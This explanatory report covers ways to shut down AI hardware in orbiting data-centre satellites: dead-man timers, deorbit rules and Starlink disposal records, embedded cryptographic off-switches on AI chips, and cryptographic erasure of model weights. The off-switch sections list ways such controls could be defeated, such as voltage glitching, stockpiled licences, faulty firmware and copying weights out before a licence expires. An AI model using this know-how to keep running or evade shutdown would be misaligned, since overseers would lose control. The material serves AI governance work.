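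A false shutdown can lose more work when it interrupts a long job that runs without contact, such as training a model or processing a large set of images. Operators can limit the loss by saving the job's state regularly. If it is saved every hour, a false shutdown loses at most an hour of computing, plus the time until the payload restarts.

Default-off is a poor choice where people depend on the service for their safety, especially if the emergency in which they need it could also cut the link. A missile-warning satellite that turned itself off after losing contact with its control station might do so at the start of a war. Galaxy 15 is a less extreme example, since air traffic over Alaska still needed its navigation signals while the operator could not control the satellite. An AI payload that did similar work would need a longer time limit, or a backup on another satellite with a separate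 source of permission.

The platform should stay on in every case, so that it can receive the command that ends the shutdown. JPL's practice of trying the mildest response first suggests a sequence for an AI satellite. After one missed renewal, it could switch to its backup receiver and antennas. After three, it could cut the payload's power. After months of silence, it could begin its descent while it still had fuel and could point itself. Without contact, though, nobody could warn it about objects in its path. Passivation would come last.

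## Bringing satellites down: rules and results

Re-entry is the slowest way to permanently disable an orbiting computer, but also the most certain, because nobody can restart a computer that has burned up in the atmosphere. Disposal is better documented publicly than the other steps of a shutdown, because radar can show whether a satellite has left its orbit but not whether its processors are running.

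### Ways down

In a controlled re-entry, the operator fires the engines so that the satellite enters the atmosphere over a chosen area, usually remote ocean. From an altitude of 600 km, this requires a fairly powerful engine to slow the satellite by about 160 metres per second in a few short burns.

Electric engines, which data-centre satellites are likely to use, produce a force about equal to the weight of a few coins. That is too weak to make a satellite dive, so the operator uses them to lower the orbit gradually until air drag pulls the satellite down. The operator can still influence where it comes down by controlling it until it is very low, for instance by turning its solar panels to change the drag. SpaceX says it aims its Starlink satellites at unpopulated regions. It also says that no piece of a Starmind satellite will reach the ground with more than 15 joules of energy, about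 that of a 1.5 kg book falling one metre.

Lowering an orbit takes time, and the engine, pointing system, power supply and flight computer have to work throughout. Starlink satellites that began disposal in the six months to May 2026 took from eight days to more than five months to re-enter. A satellite that fails on the way down is left at whatever altitude it has reached.

The last option is natural decay, in which thin air gradually slows the satellite. It needs no command, fuel or working parts, so it is a backup for all the other methods. How well it works depends almost entirely on altitude.

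### How long the air takes

Starlink-32445 failed on 14 June 2026 at an altitude of about 463 km. NASA's debris software estimated that it would take 0.81 years to come down by itself. For Starmind, the estimates SpaceX (2026) gave the FCC were 1.2 years from 550 km and 1.9 years from 585 km, so starting 35 km higher increases the time by more than half.

A satellite in a circular orbit loses altitude at a rate of roughly

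C × (A / m) × ρ × √(μa)

where C is a drag coefficient of about 2.2, A is the area that meets the air, m is the mass, ρ is the density of the air, μ is a constant for the Earth's gravity (3.986 × 10¹⁴ m³/s²) and a is the distance from the Earth's centre. For Starmind, SpaceX assumes a mass of 3,000 kg, more than the two tonnes that its published power figures imply, and an average area of 400 square metres. These figures describe a tumbling satellite whose large wings catch a lot of air.

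With typical air densities for average solar activity, the formula gives the following rough results.

| Altitude | Air density (kg/m³) | Altitude lost in the first year | Time to re-entry if tumbling | Time to re-entry with wings edge-on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 km | 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 18 km | about 4 years | about 30 years |
| 1,000 km | 3.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.5 km | about 90 years | about 700 years |

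The shorter times are uncertain because an active Sun heats and expands the upper atmosphere. SpaceX's estimate of 1.2 years from 550 km is about three times what the formula gives with average densities, presumably because the company assumed a quieter Sun. With a quieter Sun, the four years from 700 km could become ten. Most satellites have less wing area for their weight, so they stay up longer. NASA's rule of thumb is that debris below 600 km falls within several years, debris at 800 km often takes centuries, and debris above 1,000 km takes a thousand years or more.

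The last column of the table applies to dawn-dusk orbits, where the Sun is off to one side of the satellite's path. Wings that face the Sun then lie in the plane of the orbit and cut through the air edge-on. If only the body and radiators create drag, as assumed in the table, the satellite takes about eight times as long to fall as it would if tumbling. A satellite that had lost its command link but was otherwise healthy would fly this way, so it would stay in orbit the longest while still having full power for its processors.

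### How fast and how surely satellites have to go

For about two decades, the usual limit for clearing low Earth orbit after a mission ended was 25 years. The Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee, a forum of space agencies, advises operators to follow this limit. ESA and the FCC have since cut their own limits to five years. ESA also requires the chance of colliding with anything larger than 1 cm on the way down to be below 1 in 1,000.

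A time limit says nothing about satellites that fail before they can start their descent, so agencies also set a minimum chance of success.

| Rule | Time limit | Chance of successful disposal |
|---|---|---|
| ESA requirements (2023) | 5 years | above 90% |
| US government standard practices (2019) | 25 years | above 90%, with a goal of 99% for constellations of 100 or more |
| FCC rules when SpaceX applied for Starmind | 5 years | at least 90%, with a goal of 99% for large constellations |

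ESA's figure covers the whole mission, including the chance that a part breaks or that debris hits the satellite first. Letizia and colleagues report that ESA is studying a minimum of 93 to 95%. The American figure of 99% is only a goal, so a company that explains its efforts and achieves 95% has not broken a rule. In July 2026, the FCC adopted a new licensing system meant to speed up approvals for large constellations. The agency will still focus its oversight on debris, among other subjects, according to the law firm Akin Gump (2026).

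None of these figures measures how well an operator can stop a satellite's payload, so a satellite that ran a forbidden job for three years and then re-entered on schedule would count as a success.

### What satellites have done in practice

ESA estimates each year how many satellites left low Earth orbit as they should, excluding those whose orbits were low enough to decay in time anyway. Over the last decade, between 5% and 85% of the satellites that had to move met the 25-year limit, depending on the year, and the trend is upwards. Between 5% and 65% met the five-year limit.

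These poor figures include satellites that nobody tried to move, so they don't show how often a command to remove AI hardware would fail. In some years, operators tried to move only 20% of the satellites that had to move, and in the best years they tried to move about 85%. Some operators had satellites without engines, and others kept earning money from a satellite until it died. The share moved successfully also peaked at about 85%, which suggests that operators who tried usually succeeded.

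ESA's method can also make the opposite error and miss real attempts. ESA infers an attempt from a change in the satellite's orbit. If the command link or engine fails before disposal begins, the satellite doesn't move, just as if the operator had never tried. So some satellites with no recorded attempt did have one that failed, but orbital data alone can't show how many.

Most of the improvement has come from operators choosing lower orbits. Among satellites under a tonne that have finished their missions since 2020, between 86 and 99% were in orbits that decay within 25 years without any action. Only 57% of heavier satellites will leave in time. Starmind's satellites would belong to the heavier group, and most would fly well above the orbits that account for the improvement.

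ESA considers even a 90% success rate too low to stop debris from accumulating, and says the rate will need to approach 100%.

### Six months of Starlink disposals

SpaceX has retired more satellites than anyone else and has to report on them to the FCC twice a year. Its report for December 2025 to May 2026 lists each satellite by number, so an outsider can check the totals (SpaceX, 2026).

SpaceX began to dispose of 415 satellites in those six months. By the time of the report, 66 had re-entered, 346 were still descending and in contact, and three were in orbit but out of contact. Including satellites that had started down earlier, 260 re-entered during the period, 176 of them first-generation, as Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX vaporizes 260 Starlink satellites in six months using Earth's atmosphere* also reports.

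Losing three out of 415 would be a failure rate of 0.7%, but that isn't a final result because most of the satellites had months of descent left. The list also leaves out any satellites that failed in service and never started their descent, which SpaceX lists separately under "disposal failures".

| Satellite | Date of failure | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| Starlink-34343 | 29 March 2026 | First generation |
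| Starlink-11678 | 3 June 2026 | Second generation |
| Starlink-36253 | 6 June 2026 | First generation |
| Starlink-32445 | 14 June 2026 | Second generation |

Only the first of these four cases falls within the reporting period. The other three happened within 12 days in June, before SpaceX filed the report on 1 July. The company suspects hardware failure in all four and says it has removed "sensitive components" from future designs. It doesn't name the components, so it isn't clear whether the four satellites had the same weakness.

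The first-generation licence requires an extra report if three or more disposals fail within a year. Four satellites failed in 11 weeks, but SpaceX counts two under each licence, so these four alone do not trigger the requirement.

In its March filing, SpaceX reported one inactive satellite in orbit. By late June, it had lost contact with or control of at least five satellites that were still in orbit, a very small number for a fleet of this size. These were the two that failed in June and had not yet re-entered, and the three silent satellites from the disposal list.

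The failure rate can also be roughly estimated from the report. SpaceX gives the total number of collision-avoidance manoeuvres and the average per satellite, which imply a fleet of about 9,800. Four failures in six and a half months is about one a year for every 1,300 satellites, or a 0.4% chance that a given satellite will fail during a five-year life. Including the two other silent satellites and Starlink-35956, discussed below, raises this to about 0.7%. SpaceX is meeting the 99% goal on either estimate. No other large operator has published a comparable record.

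### What counts as a disposal failure

Under the FCC's definition, which SpaceX quotes in its report, a second-generation Starlink satellite counts as a disposal failure if it can no longer manoeuvre properly after SpaceX has raised it from its release orbit. That orbit is about 300 km up, and SpaceX tests satellites there. A satellite that arrives broken does not count. Excluding it is sensible for a debris rule, because it falls within weeks, but this makes the failure rate look lower than the rate at which satellites stop obeying commands.

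Starlink-35956 is harder to classify. SpaceX lost contact with it on 17 December 2025 at an altitude of 418 km, after a fault vented its propellant tank, lowered its orbit by about 4 km and released a few trackable pieces. According to the July report, SpaceX had already taken the satellite out of service on 11 December, and it re-entered on 17 January. It does not appear among the disposal failures.

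On a plain reading of the definition, Starlink-35956 should be on the list. It was more than 100 km above its release altitude and could no longer manoeuvre. Its quick re-entry can't explain its absence, since Starlink-11678 is on the list and came down only 22 days after failing. SpaceX may count a satellite as "raised" only once it has finished its climb, and Starlink-35956, launched that November, was still climbing. Starlink-1525 and Starlink-1276 are also missing, though both lost contact after starting their descent.

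These choices change the count by only a few satellites, but the definition has a larger gap for AI hardware because it covers only the ability to manoeuvre. SpaceX would not have to report a satellite that steered perfectly but whose processors kept running after a shutdown command. A regulator that wanted to know how reliably operators can switch off AI payloads would have to request that information separately, for example by requiring operators to log every shutdown command and whether the current to the processors fell.

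The FCC also requires SpaceX to add up how long its failed second-generation satellites will stay in orbit. In July, the total was 0.81 "object-years", all from Starlink-32445. The FCC's 2022 licence set a limit of 100, and Tom's Hardware reported that the agency can pause further launches if the fleet exceeds its debris thresholds. Unlike a simple count of failed satellites, this total depends on altitude. SpaceX could lose more than 120 satellites at 463 km before reaching the limit, but two failures at 1,000 km would be enough to reach it, even if the satellites tumbled.

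### Retiring satellites early

SpaceX keeps its failure rate low partly by retiring satellites before they break. Of the 415 that began disposal, 210 had been in service for less than five years. On 8 March 2026 alone, it began bringing down 46 satellites, all but one of which had been in service for less than five years. The company says it acts on long-term reliability forecasts and, to avoid stranding a few satellites, may bring down many that would never have failed.

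Suppose a satellite has a 0.5% chance of failing completely in each of its first four years and a 3% chance in each of the next three. An operator that retires its satellites after four years loses control of about 2% of them. If it kept the same satellites, with the same command links, for seven years, it would lose control of more than 10%.

Early retirement is a good policy for AI satellites too, since a satellite is easiest to dispose of while it still obeys commands. Retiring satellites early is cheaper for SpaceX than for most companies because SpaceX builds its own satellites and rockets. An operator that had borrowed money to put expensive processors in orbit would have a reason to keep them running as long as they worked. But AI chips become outdated quickly, so the financial loss from retiring a five-year-old satellite may be small.

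### Iridium's first satellites

Iridium, an American satellite telephone company, shows how disposal can turn out for a large constellation that flies higher and retires later. It launched 95 first-generation satellites between 1997 and 2002 into orbits about 780 km up. They were supposed to last five to eight years, but many worked for nearly twenty, until replacements arrived. By the end of 2019, Iridium had retired the last of the 65 or so that it could still command. About 30 others had failed in orbit and remained there.

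Iridium lost control of nearly a third of its satellites before it could dispose of them, while the estimate for Starlink is less than 1%. The comparison isn't quite fair to Iridium, because its figure covers whole lifetimes of up to two decades with 1990s technology, and the Starlink estimate comes from half a year of a mostly young fleet. Iridium's failed satellites can also still be counted, because there is so little air at 780 km to bring them down, whereas dead Starlink satellites soon burn up.

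Dead satellites at this height endanger working ones. In February 2009, a defunct Russian satellite, Cosmos 2251, hit and destroyed the working satellite Iridium 33. ESA's 2026 report still lists fragments of both among the objects that pass close to active satellites.

### Why the FCC stopped at 600 km

Most of Starmind would fly at around Iridium's altitude or higher. In the sample layout from March, no satellite would be below 686 km. The FCC then asked for debris information that was missing from SpaceX's January application. SpaceX replied on 29 May, adding two groups at 550 to 585 km and supplying a collision analysis for only those two. It promised to supply the rest before launching anything higher.

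The FCC took the same approach in November. It accepted the debris plan for the two lower bands, according to GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026). Before using the other four, SpaceX must apply to modify its licence and submit a final debris plan. SatNews (2026) reported that in January the agency had similarly put off a decision on 14,988 Starlink satellites meant for orbits above 600 km.

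The two lower bands have room for at most 199,880 satellites, so at least 800,000 of the million have no accepted debris plan. SpaceX could meet its November 2035 deadline for the first 100,000 satellites without placing any above 600 km, but it would have to go higher to meet the next deadline, which requires half the constellation by November 2038 (*FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*).

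The higher orbits are difficult probably because a satellite that dies there has longer to hit something as it drifts down. The FCC wants the chance that a satellite collides with a large object to be below 1 in 1,000, and it lets operators assume that a satellite able to dodge has no risk. The remaining risk comes from a satellite that dies, which SpaceX puts at about 1 in 3,800 from 550 km and 1 in 1,400 from 585 km, the top of the lower bands. If the risk grew in proportion to time in orbit, a tumbling satellite that took 90 years to fall from 1,000 km would have about a 3% chance of a collision, some 30 times the limit.

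Even the lower figures depend on a generous assumption. SpaceX counted only the 100 square metres of each satellite's body and radiators as a target and left out the 700 square metres of solar wings, because the wings of Starlink satellites produced very little debris in high-speed impact tests. It did include the wings in the drag calculation, because they help to bring the satellite down. Both choices are defensible, but both favour SpaceX. If the wings were counted as a target, the risk at 585 km would be about eight times as high and would exceed the limit.

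Satellites in higher orbits may also carry too little fuel to come down quickly. SpaceX told the FCC that each satellite will keep enough in reserve to change its speed by at least 50 metres per second at the end of its life. From 585 km, this lowers the orbit by about 90 km, to a height where air drag would bring the satellite down in about a year. From 1,000 km, the same reserve lowers it only to about 900 km, where it could stay for decades. Getting from 1,000 km to 500 km would take about 260 metres per second.

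SpaceX's *Technical Information to Supplement Schedule S*, part of its original application, describes two alternatives to re-entry, which are orbits around the Earth above 2,000 km and orbits around the Sun. The FCC has deferred its decision on both. SpaceX had not yet chosen specific Earth orbits, but said that satellites would take more than 200 years to sink from them back to 2,000 km. It argues that moving satellites to these orbits may be more reliable than waiting for atmospheric drag to bring them down.

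Raising a satellite from 1,000 to 2,000 km, however, takes a change in speed of about 450 metres per second, more than bringing it down. Sending it into orbit around the Sun takes at least 3,000 metres per second with a powerful engine, and more than twice that with an electric one. In either orbit, it would have sunlight for centuries, so passivation alone would have to keep its processors off.

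### Cosmos 954 and the case for a separate backup

The engines, command link and flight computer needed to bring a satellite down are all on the platform. If the platform fails, the operator loses the means of disposal just when disposal becomes urgent. This happened to the Soviet Union with satellites that carried nuclear reactors.

The reactors powered radars that tracked ships, and the satellites had to fly at only about 250 km to get a strong echo. At that height, air drag would have brought a reactor down within weeks. To prevent this, each satellite was supposed to dispose of its reactor at the end of its mission by separating it and boosting it to an orbit above 900 km, where it could stay for centuries while the fuel became less radioactive.

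Cosmos 954 went into orbit in September 1977 and was out of control by early January. Its reactor never separated, and on 24 January 1978 the satellite re-entered over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris across about 124,000 square kilometres. Canadian and American teams searched for months and recovered only about 0.1% of the fuel.

The Soviet Union stopped launching these satellites for two years and added a backup. The new version could eject the fuel core from the reactor. If the boost failed, the bare fuel would burn up and disperse high in the atmosphere instead of reaching the ground inside a protective casing.

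The backup was soon tested in practice, when Cosmos 1402 failed to boost its reactor at the end of 1982 and the core separated. The rest of the satellite fell into the Indian Ocean in January 1983, and the core burned up over the South Atlantic two weeks later. In April 1988, controllers lost contact with another of these satellites, Cosmos 1900. They could not command it as its orbit sank over the next five months. On 30 September, days before it would have re-entered, an automatic system separated the reactor and boosted it to an orbit more than 700 km up.

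Cosmos 1900 is the closest precedent for disposing of an AI satellite that has stopped responding to commands. The system worked because it detected the problem on board and needed no permission from the ground. Its trigger was also much better than the one on the Oko satellites, which blew up after merely losing contact. But the engineers behind the redesign probably did not foresee that ejecting a core, which opened the reactor's cooling circuit, would release droplets of liquid metal. Sixteen satellites leaked these droplets into orbits that other satellites use. The FCC still asks every applicant whether its satellites carry liquids that would persist as droplets, and SpaceX says that Starmind's will not.

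ESA is considering separate backups for ordinary satellites. According to Letizia and colleagues, its studies suggest that deorbit systems independent of the platform could raise the chance of success to 95%. In principle, the chance could reach 99% if the platform succeeds 90% of the time and an unrelated backup works in 90% of the remaining cases. At 95%, the backup would rescue only half of the satellites that would otherwise be stranded. ESA's figure is provisional, but some caution is reasonable because a collision or an explosion can destroy the platform and the backup together.

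Such a backup might be a sail or tape with its own battery and timer, like the one that brought down Prox-1. A plain sail needs air drag, so it would do little at 1,000 km. A separate spacecraft could instead collect the dead satellite. The US Space Force has given Starfish Space a $52.5 million contract to do this for some of its satellites, which need no special fittings, according to Payload's *Starfish Wins SDA Deorbit-As-A-Service Contract*. This makes sense for a few valuable or dangerous objects, but it would be an expensive way to remove dead satellites from a mass-produced fleet.

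SpaceX's plans for Starmind rely on the platform. In its January application, the company promises redundant engines and rules out tethers. In May, it named the battery and the propulsion system as examples of parts without enough redundancy, whose loss to a small piece of debris would prevent disposal. It said it would design the satellites to keep the chance of such a strike below 1 in 10,000. Below 600 km, a satellite that lost these parts would still come down within about two years if it tumbled, because air drag would slow it whatever had failed on board. The satellites planned for 1,000 km would need some other backup.

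## Off-switches built into AI chips

All the shutdown methods described so far depend on the platform, so an intruder who took over the flight computer might be able to keep the AI processors running. An embedded off-switch is circuitry inside an AI chip that disables the chip unless it keeps receiving fresh cryptographic permission. Without that permission, the processors would stop even if the platform kept supplying power.

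The idea comes from export control. Governments that restrict sales of AI chips want smuggled chips to be useless, but nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place and may be offline. The chip therefore has to stop working by default, like a payload with a dead-man timer.

### How a chip gets permission to run

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes scattering thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each chip. Every block does some small but essential part of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or steering data left or right. It works like this:

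1. When the chip powers on, every block has a usage allowance of zero, so the chip can't compute.
2. Each block generates a random 128-bit number, called a nonce.
3. A controller on the chip collects the nonces and sends them to the authoriser, whoever has the power to grant permission.
4. The authoriser signs each nonce with a private key and sends back the result, which is the licence.
5. Each block checks its licence using a public key built into its wiring. If the licence is valid, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
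6. The block subtracts one from the allowance for each operation it performs. At zero, it stops doing its part of the work until another licence arrives.

To shut the chip down, the authoriser stops signing. Resending an old licence doesn't work, because the block has a new nonce by then. A million chips with 1,000 blocks each, renewed twice a day for five years, would use about 3.65 trillion nonces. The chance that a new nonce matches any of them is about 1 in 10²⁶.

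The allowance is measured in operations rather than hours, so a licence that lasts a day at full speed lasts two days at half speed. Anyone who needs a job to end by a certain time would still need a clock on the platform.

Resetting the chips' permission to zero at every power-on is useful in orbit. If the platform cuts the payload's power, even for a second, the chips lose any remaining permission. They can't restart by themselves when the power returns, even if the flight software turns them on by mistake.

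### Why there are thousands of blocks

If a chip has only one lock, attackers need to defeat only that lock. They might use a voltage spike or a laser pulse to make it skip its check, or bypass it with a focused ion beam, a laboratory tool that can cut and rewire circuits. Petrie mainly considers a secret project with a billion dollars that is trying to unlock 10,000 chips or more. It would have to defeat the security blocks on every chip without damaging the ordinary circuits, which designers would place right beside those blocks.

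Suppose the attackers have a 99% chance of defeating each block cleanly. If a chip has 1,000 blocks and they need to defeat all of them, their chance of success is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000.

This assumes that the blocks fail independently, but a mistake in a shared design could open all of them at once. Petrie therefore recommends mixing several designs on each chip. One design replaces the random number with a counter stored in antifuses, which are tiny links that a chip can close permanently. Another uses secret keys instead of a public one, in case quantum computers break the signatures.

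A third design uses no cryptography. Each block shares 10,000 secret bits with the authoriser, and the nonce determines which 50 of them the licence must contain. After about 100 monthly licences, an eavesdropper might know half the secret bits and would have to guess about 25 of the 50 in each new licence. That takes about 2²⁵ tries, or roughly a year if the block allows one try per second. This protection is weak on its own, but it would still stop the chip if somebody had broken the other designs.

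### What the blocks cost

Petrie estimates that a block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. At that size, 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers this budget tight. Makers of smartcards and payment terminals have found that protecting small circuits from voltage attacks, or from spies who measure their power use, takes extra space and design effort. But the chip has room for larger blocks. Even at ten times the size, 1,000 of them would take up only 0.5% of it.

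The chip also has to send out its nonces, which Petrie estimates at about 10 kB of data per renewal. That looks low for thousands of blocks, since 1,000 nonces of 16 bytes each make 16 kB and 10,000 make 160 kB. Even 160 kB is trivial for an ordinary data centre, but Petrie worries that owners of computers deliberately kept off the internet may not want any data to leave, in case it carries secrets.

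### Firmware licences and sealed enclosures

A cheaper method puts the check in firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a licence as a small signed file containing the chip's identity, a licence number and an allowed number of clock cycles. The paper's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, about a week's work for an H100. The chip accepts a licence only if the licence number is higher than any it has used before. It then counts down the cycles and halts when they run out.

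Developers could add an off-switch without new hardware if the chip already refuses altered or outdated firmware and has secure permanent memory. Nvidia's public documents suggest that the H100 meets both conditions. Petrie estimated that developers could produce a first version in three months and a more robust one in six.

The weakness is that everything depends on one piece of software. If the manufacturer ever signs a faulty version, owners can keep using it on any chip that hasn't since blocked it. Nvidia made a similar mistake in 2021, when it limited how fast some graphics cards could mine cryptocurrency and then released a test driver that removed the limit. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) defends firmware controls because they would reduce the number of working smuggled chips, even though they wouldn't be perfectly secure.

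Owners can also stockpile firmware licences and use them to keep chips running after the authoriser stops issuing new ones. Limited secure memory may also restrict how many licences a chip can use. If a chip has 100 spare bits and uses one for each licence, each licence must last at least 18 days to cover five years, which is a long time to wait for a shutdown.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system, called flexHEG, that seals the AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor, which monitors everything going in and out. The guarantee processor could block the chip unless the owner installed an update every three months, or more often if the rules required it. It could also prove to outsiders how much computing went into training a model, or refuse to run a model without approved safeguards.

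*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes an enclosure with sensors that trigger a tamper response if somebody tries to open it. The response wipes the secret keys inside and can also disable the chip permanently by blowing microscopic fuses. The proposal keeps this response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely, which means it protects the off-switch but can't serve as one. The guarantee processor would switch the chip off, and it would need a reliable clock to enforce time limits.

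### What anyone has built

Ansari grades 20 ways of governing AI hardware by how close they are to use. "Near-term" means a mechanism needs engineering but no basic research. "Requires R&D" means it is technically plausible but has no working prototype.

| Mechanism | Ansari's grade in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licence checks using the security features of existing chips | Near-term |
| Licence checks that can withstand a hostile state | Requires R&D |
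| Embedded off-switches | Requires R&D |
| FlexHEGs | Requires R&D |
| Remote disablement by a government | Requires R&D technically, speculative politically |

Nobody is publicly known to have built an embedded off-switch or a flexHEG, let alone flown one in space. The closest commercial product Ansari mentions is Intel On Demand, which unlocks extra features on a processor when the customer pays for them. The Starcloud-1 satellite carries an Nvidia H100, and Nvidia says its GPUs have no kill switches.

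Earlier forecasts were more hopeful. In 2024, Petrie thought firmware licensing could reach chips within a year. That November, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judged in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that engineers could design and test one kind of flexHEG in less than two years and add it to existing chips, but they warned that most of the mechanisms they reviewed needed years of research. The engineering may be no harder than the forecasters thought, but chip makers have had little reason to start.

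### How the designs would cope in orbit

Petrie mentions satellites only as an emergency way to deliver licences to chips on the ground, so the points below about chips in orbit are inferences from the designs.

Radiation is much more likely to shut a chip down by mistake than to prevent a shutdown. If a particle flips a bit in one block's counter and gives it a huge allowance, the other blocks' allowances still run out on time. If the flip sets the counter to zero, that block stops and the whole chip produces errors until the next renewal. Permanent damage to a block could disable the chip for good. With 10,000 blocks, even a one-in-a-million chance of permanent failure per block per year would disable about 1% of chips annually. A one-in-100,000 chance would disable nearly 10%, about as many as Forethought expects to lose to all other chip failures together. Using fewer blocks, or adding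 spare circuits to each one, would reduce the problem.

A public key built into a chip's wiring should survive fairly well, because it can't flip like a bit in memory. But nobody can replace it, and all chips made from the same pattern share it. If the authoriser lost the matching private key, every one of those chips would stop when its allowance ran out, and no technician could swap them. If a thief copied the private key, the off-switch would be useless for the rest of the satellites' lives.

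The command link would also have to carry many licences. A common type of signature is 64 bytes long, so a chip with 1,000 blocks needs 64 kB of licences at each renewal, and a satellite with 100 such chips needs 6.4 MB. A laser link can deliver that almost instantly. A backup radio at 4,000 bits a second would take about three and a half hours, but a single mid-latitude ground station has only 45 minutes of contact a day. If the lasers failed, the chips would soon stop, even though the operator could still send ordinary commands.

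The exchange also has to work in both directions. If a satellite's transmitter has failed, an operator can still renew a simple timer on it, but can't sign a nonce that the satellite is unable to send. The variant with a counter avoids this problem because the authoriser can work out the next number in advance, though this also makes it possible to stockpile licences.

Each restart sets the chip's allowance back to zero, so the chip can't work until the next pass. With one mid-latitude station, that wait averages nearly four hours, and a chip that restarted once a week would lose about 2% of its working time. Restarts also use up antifuses. Petrie allows 2,000 antifuses for daily licences over five years, which leaves fewer than 200 to spare. A chip that restarted every few days might run out before the end of its mission and never work again.

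Physical tampering, one of the main threats on the ground, would be far harder after launch. Attackers would have to reach the satellite, open it and do laboratory work on chips a few centimetres across. They could still tamper with the chips earlier, in the factory or during satellite assembly. Ansari considers a back door added during manufacturing the most serious threat from a hostile state, even on the ground, because it can affect a whole production run instead of one chip at a time. Petrie proposes taking apart a sample of finished chips and checking them against the design, which for a satellite has to happen before launch.

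Some attacks that sound physical don't require touching the chip. In Plundervolt, which Ansari lists, researchers used software to lower an Intel processor's voltage until its protected section made mistakes. An intruder who controlled a satellite's power system might try something similar. Thousands of separate blocks would be a good defence, since the same disturbance would have to defeat them all without ruining the computation.

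FlexHEGs are less attractive in orbit, where physical tampering is unlikely but the tamper response could still go off by mistake. Vibration during launch or repeated heating and cooling might trigger a sensor, and if the response blew the fuses, the chip would be lost. The enclosure also has to let out a lot of heat without giving an attacker a way in. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) raises this problem for chips on the ground. In orbit, there is also no air to help with cooling.

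Everything except firmware has to be in place before launch, and updating firmware after launch is risky because nobody can reach the chips to restore the old version.

For a satellite, an embedded off-switch would mainly be a backup. Theft of the hardware is hardly a concern, and the platform can stop the chips sooner by cutting their power. The off-switch would matter if the platform's power switches had stuck closed, if an intruder controlled the flight computer, or if the operator refused an order to stop. In the last case, it would work only if somebody other than the operator issued the licences.

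### Erasing a model by destroying its key

Stopping a chip leaves the AI model in storage. A model consists mostly of its weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training, and a large model can fill a terabyte. Overwriting that much storage at two gigabytes a second takes more than eight minutes. Overwriting may also miss old copies, because flash memory sets aside worn or spare areas that ordinary commands can't reach.

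Cryptographic erasure is faster because the satellite only has to destroy a key, which may be just 32 bytes long. The operator stores the weights only in encrypted form, and the chip decrypts them when it loads the model. Once the satellite destroys every copy of the key, nobody can read the terabyte of encrypted data that remains. The satellite should then cut the payload's power to clear the readable weights from working memory.

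The erasure is permanent only if nobody else has the key. An operator who keeps a copy on the ground can undo a mistaken erasure, but a thief who finds that copy can undo an erasure too. A satellite could keep the key only in memory that loses its contents without power, and receive it again from the ground at every start. Any power cut would then make the stored model unreadable on board. As with the usage allowance, the drawback is that the satellite can't resume work after a restart until it has contact with the ground.

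Radiation could also corrupt a key and erase a model by accident. Keeping several copies of the key on board prevents this, but a shutdown then has to destroy all of them.

Copies of the weights on the ground and on other satellites would remain, as with any erasure. A laser link running at ten gigabits a second could also send a terabyte to another machine in under 15 minutes, long before a licence lasting several days ran out. Ansari notes that nobody can recall weights once a developer has published them.

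FlexHEGs could limit the number of readable copies of a model's weights. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the guarantee processor encrypt the weights before they leave the enclosure, so that only approved devices can decrypt them. An authoriser could then in principle stop the model everywhere by stopping those devices. This works only if the weights have never existed in readable form outside those devices, so developers would have to use the system from the start of training.

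### The argument over kill switches

In August 2025, soon after a Chinese regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its chips, the company published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a blog post by its chief security officer, David Reber Jr. (MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025)). Reber argues that a kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Nvidia's GPUs are in medical scanners and air-traffic radar systems, and a single weakness could let somebody disable them all. Reber compares the idea to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

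The post also cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip from 1993 that gave the US government a way to read users' messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and the back door made people distrust the whole system. The best-known flaw, which Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories reported in 1994, was a 16-bit check that users could defeat by trial and error to stop the government from reading their messages. A 128-bit nonce and a modern signature remove that weakness, though new designs may have other flaws.

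Petrie's design answers part of Nvidia's objection. The blocks contain no secret that a hacker could extract and use against other chips, and there is no "off" command to forge. But the authoriser becomes the single point of failure. Petrie acknowledges that an attacker who destroyed all the signing keys would permanently disable the chips. An attacker who only kept the signing system offline, or jammed the links to the satellites, would stop the chips for as long as the attack lasted. In a war, such attacks could be an effective weapon against an enemy's orbital data centres.

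Petrie suggests keeping backups of the keys in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and issuing licences that last for days, so that the authoriser has time to find another route. These are sensible precautions, but the multi-day licences give less protection than they seem to, because a satellite whose chips restart during the attack loses its remaining days at once. An attacker who could also trigger restarts would not have to wait for any licences to expire.

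Nvidia has a stronger argument when it objects to controls that act without the owner's knowledge and consent. That objection doesn't apply to every off-switch, because an operator could order one for its own satellites and hold the keys itself. Such a switch would protect the operator against intruders, but it would not help a government stop an operator that refused to use it.

Ansari expects many countries to reject chips if a foreign government holds the keys to turn them off, and the United States would hold most of that power today. Petrie and colleagues accept that a worldwide system for controlling AI chips could be badly abused. They propose that several major states approve any rules, or that the hardware only verify how people use chips while governments handle enforcement. Nobody has worked out a detailed design for shared control.

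If five states must all sign a shutdown command, any one of them can block it, whereas if all five must sign a licence to keep running, any one can cause a shutdown by refusing. Requiring only three of the five signatures prevents a single state from doing either. But a fleet of a million satellites, each with 100 chips of 1,000 blocks, would need 100 billion signatures a day, or more than a million a second. No official could review each one, so each state would have to leave its key in an automatic system, which is easier to break into than a safe.

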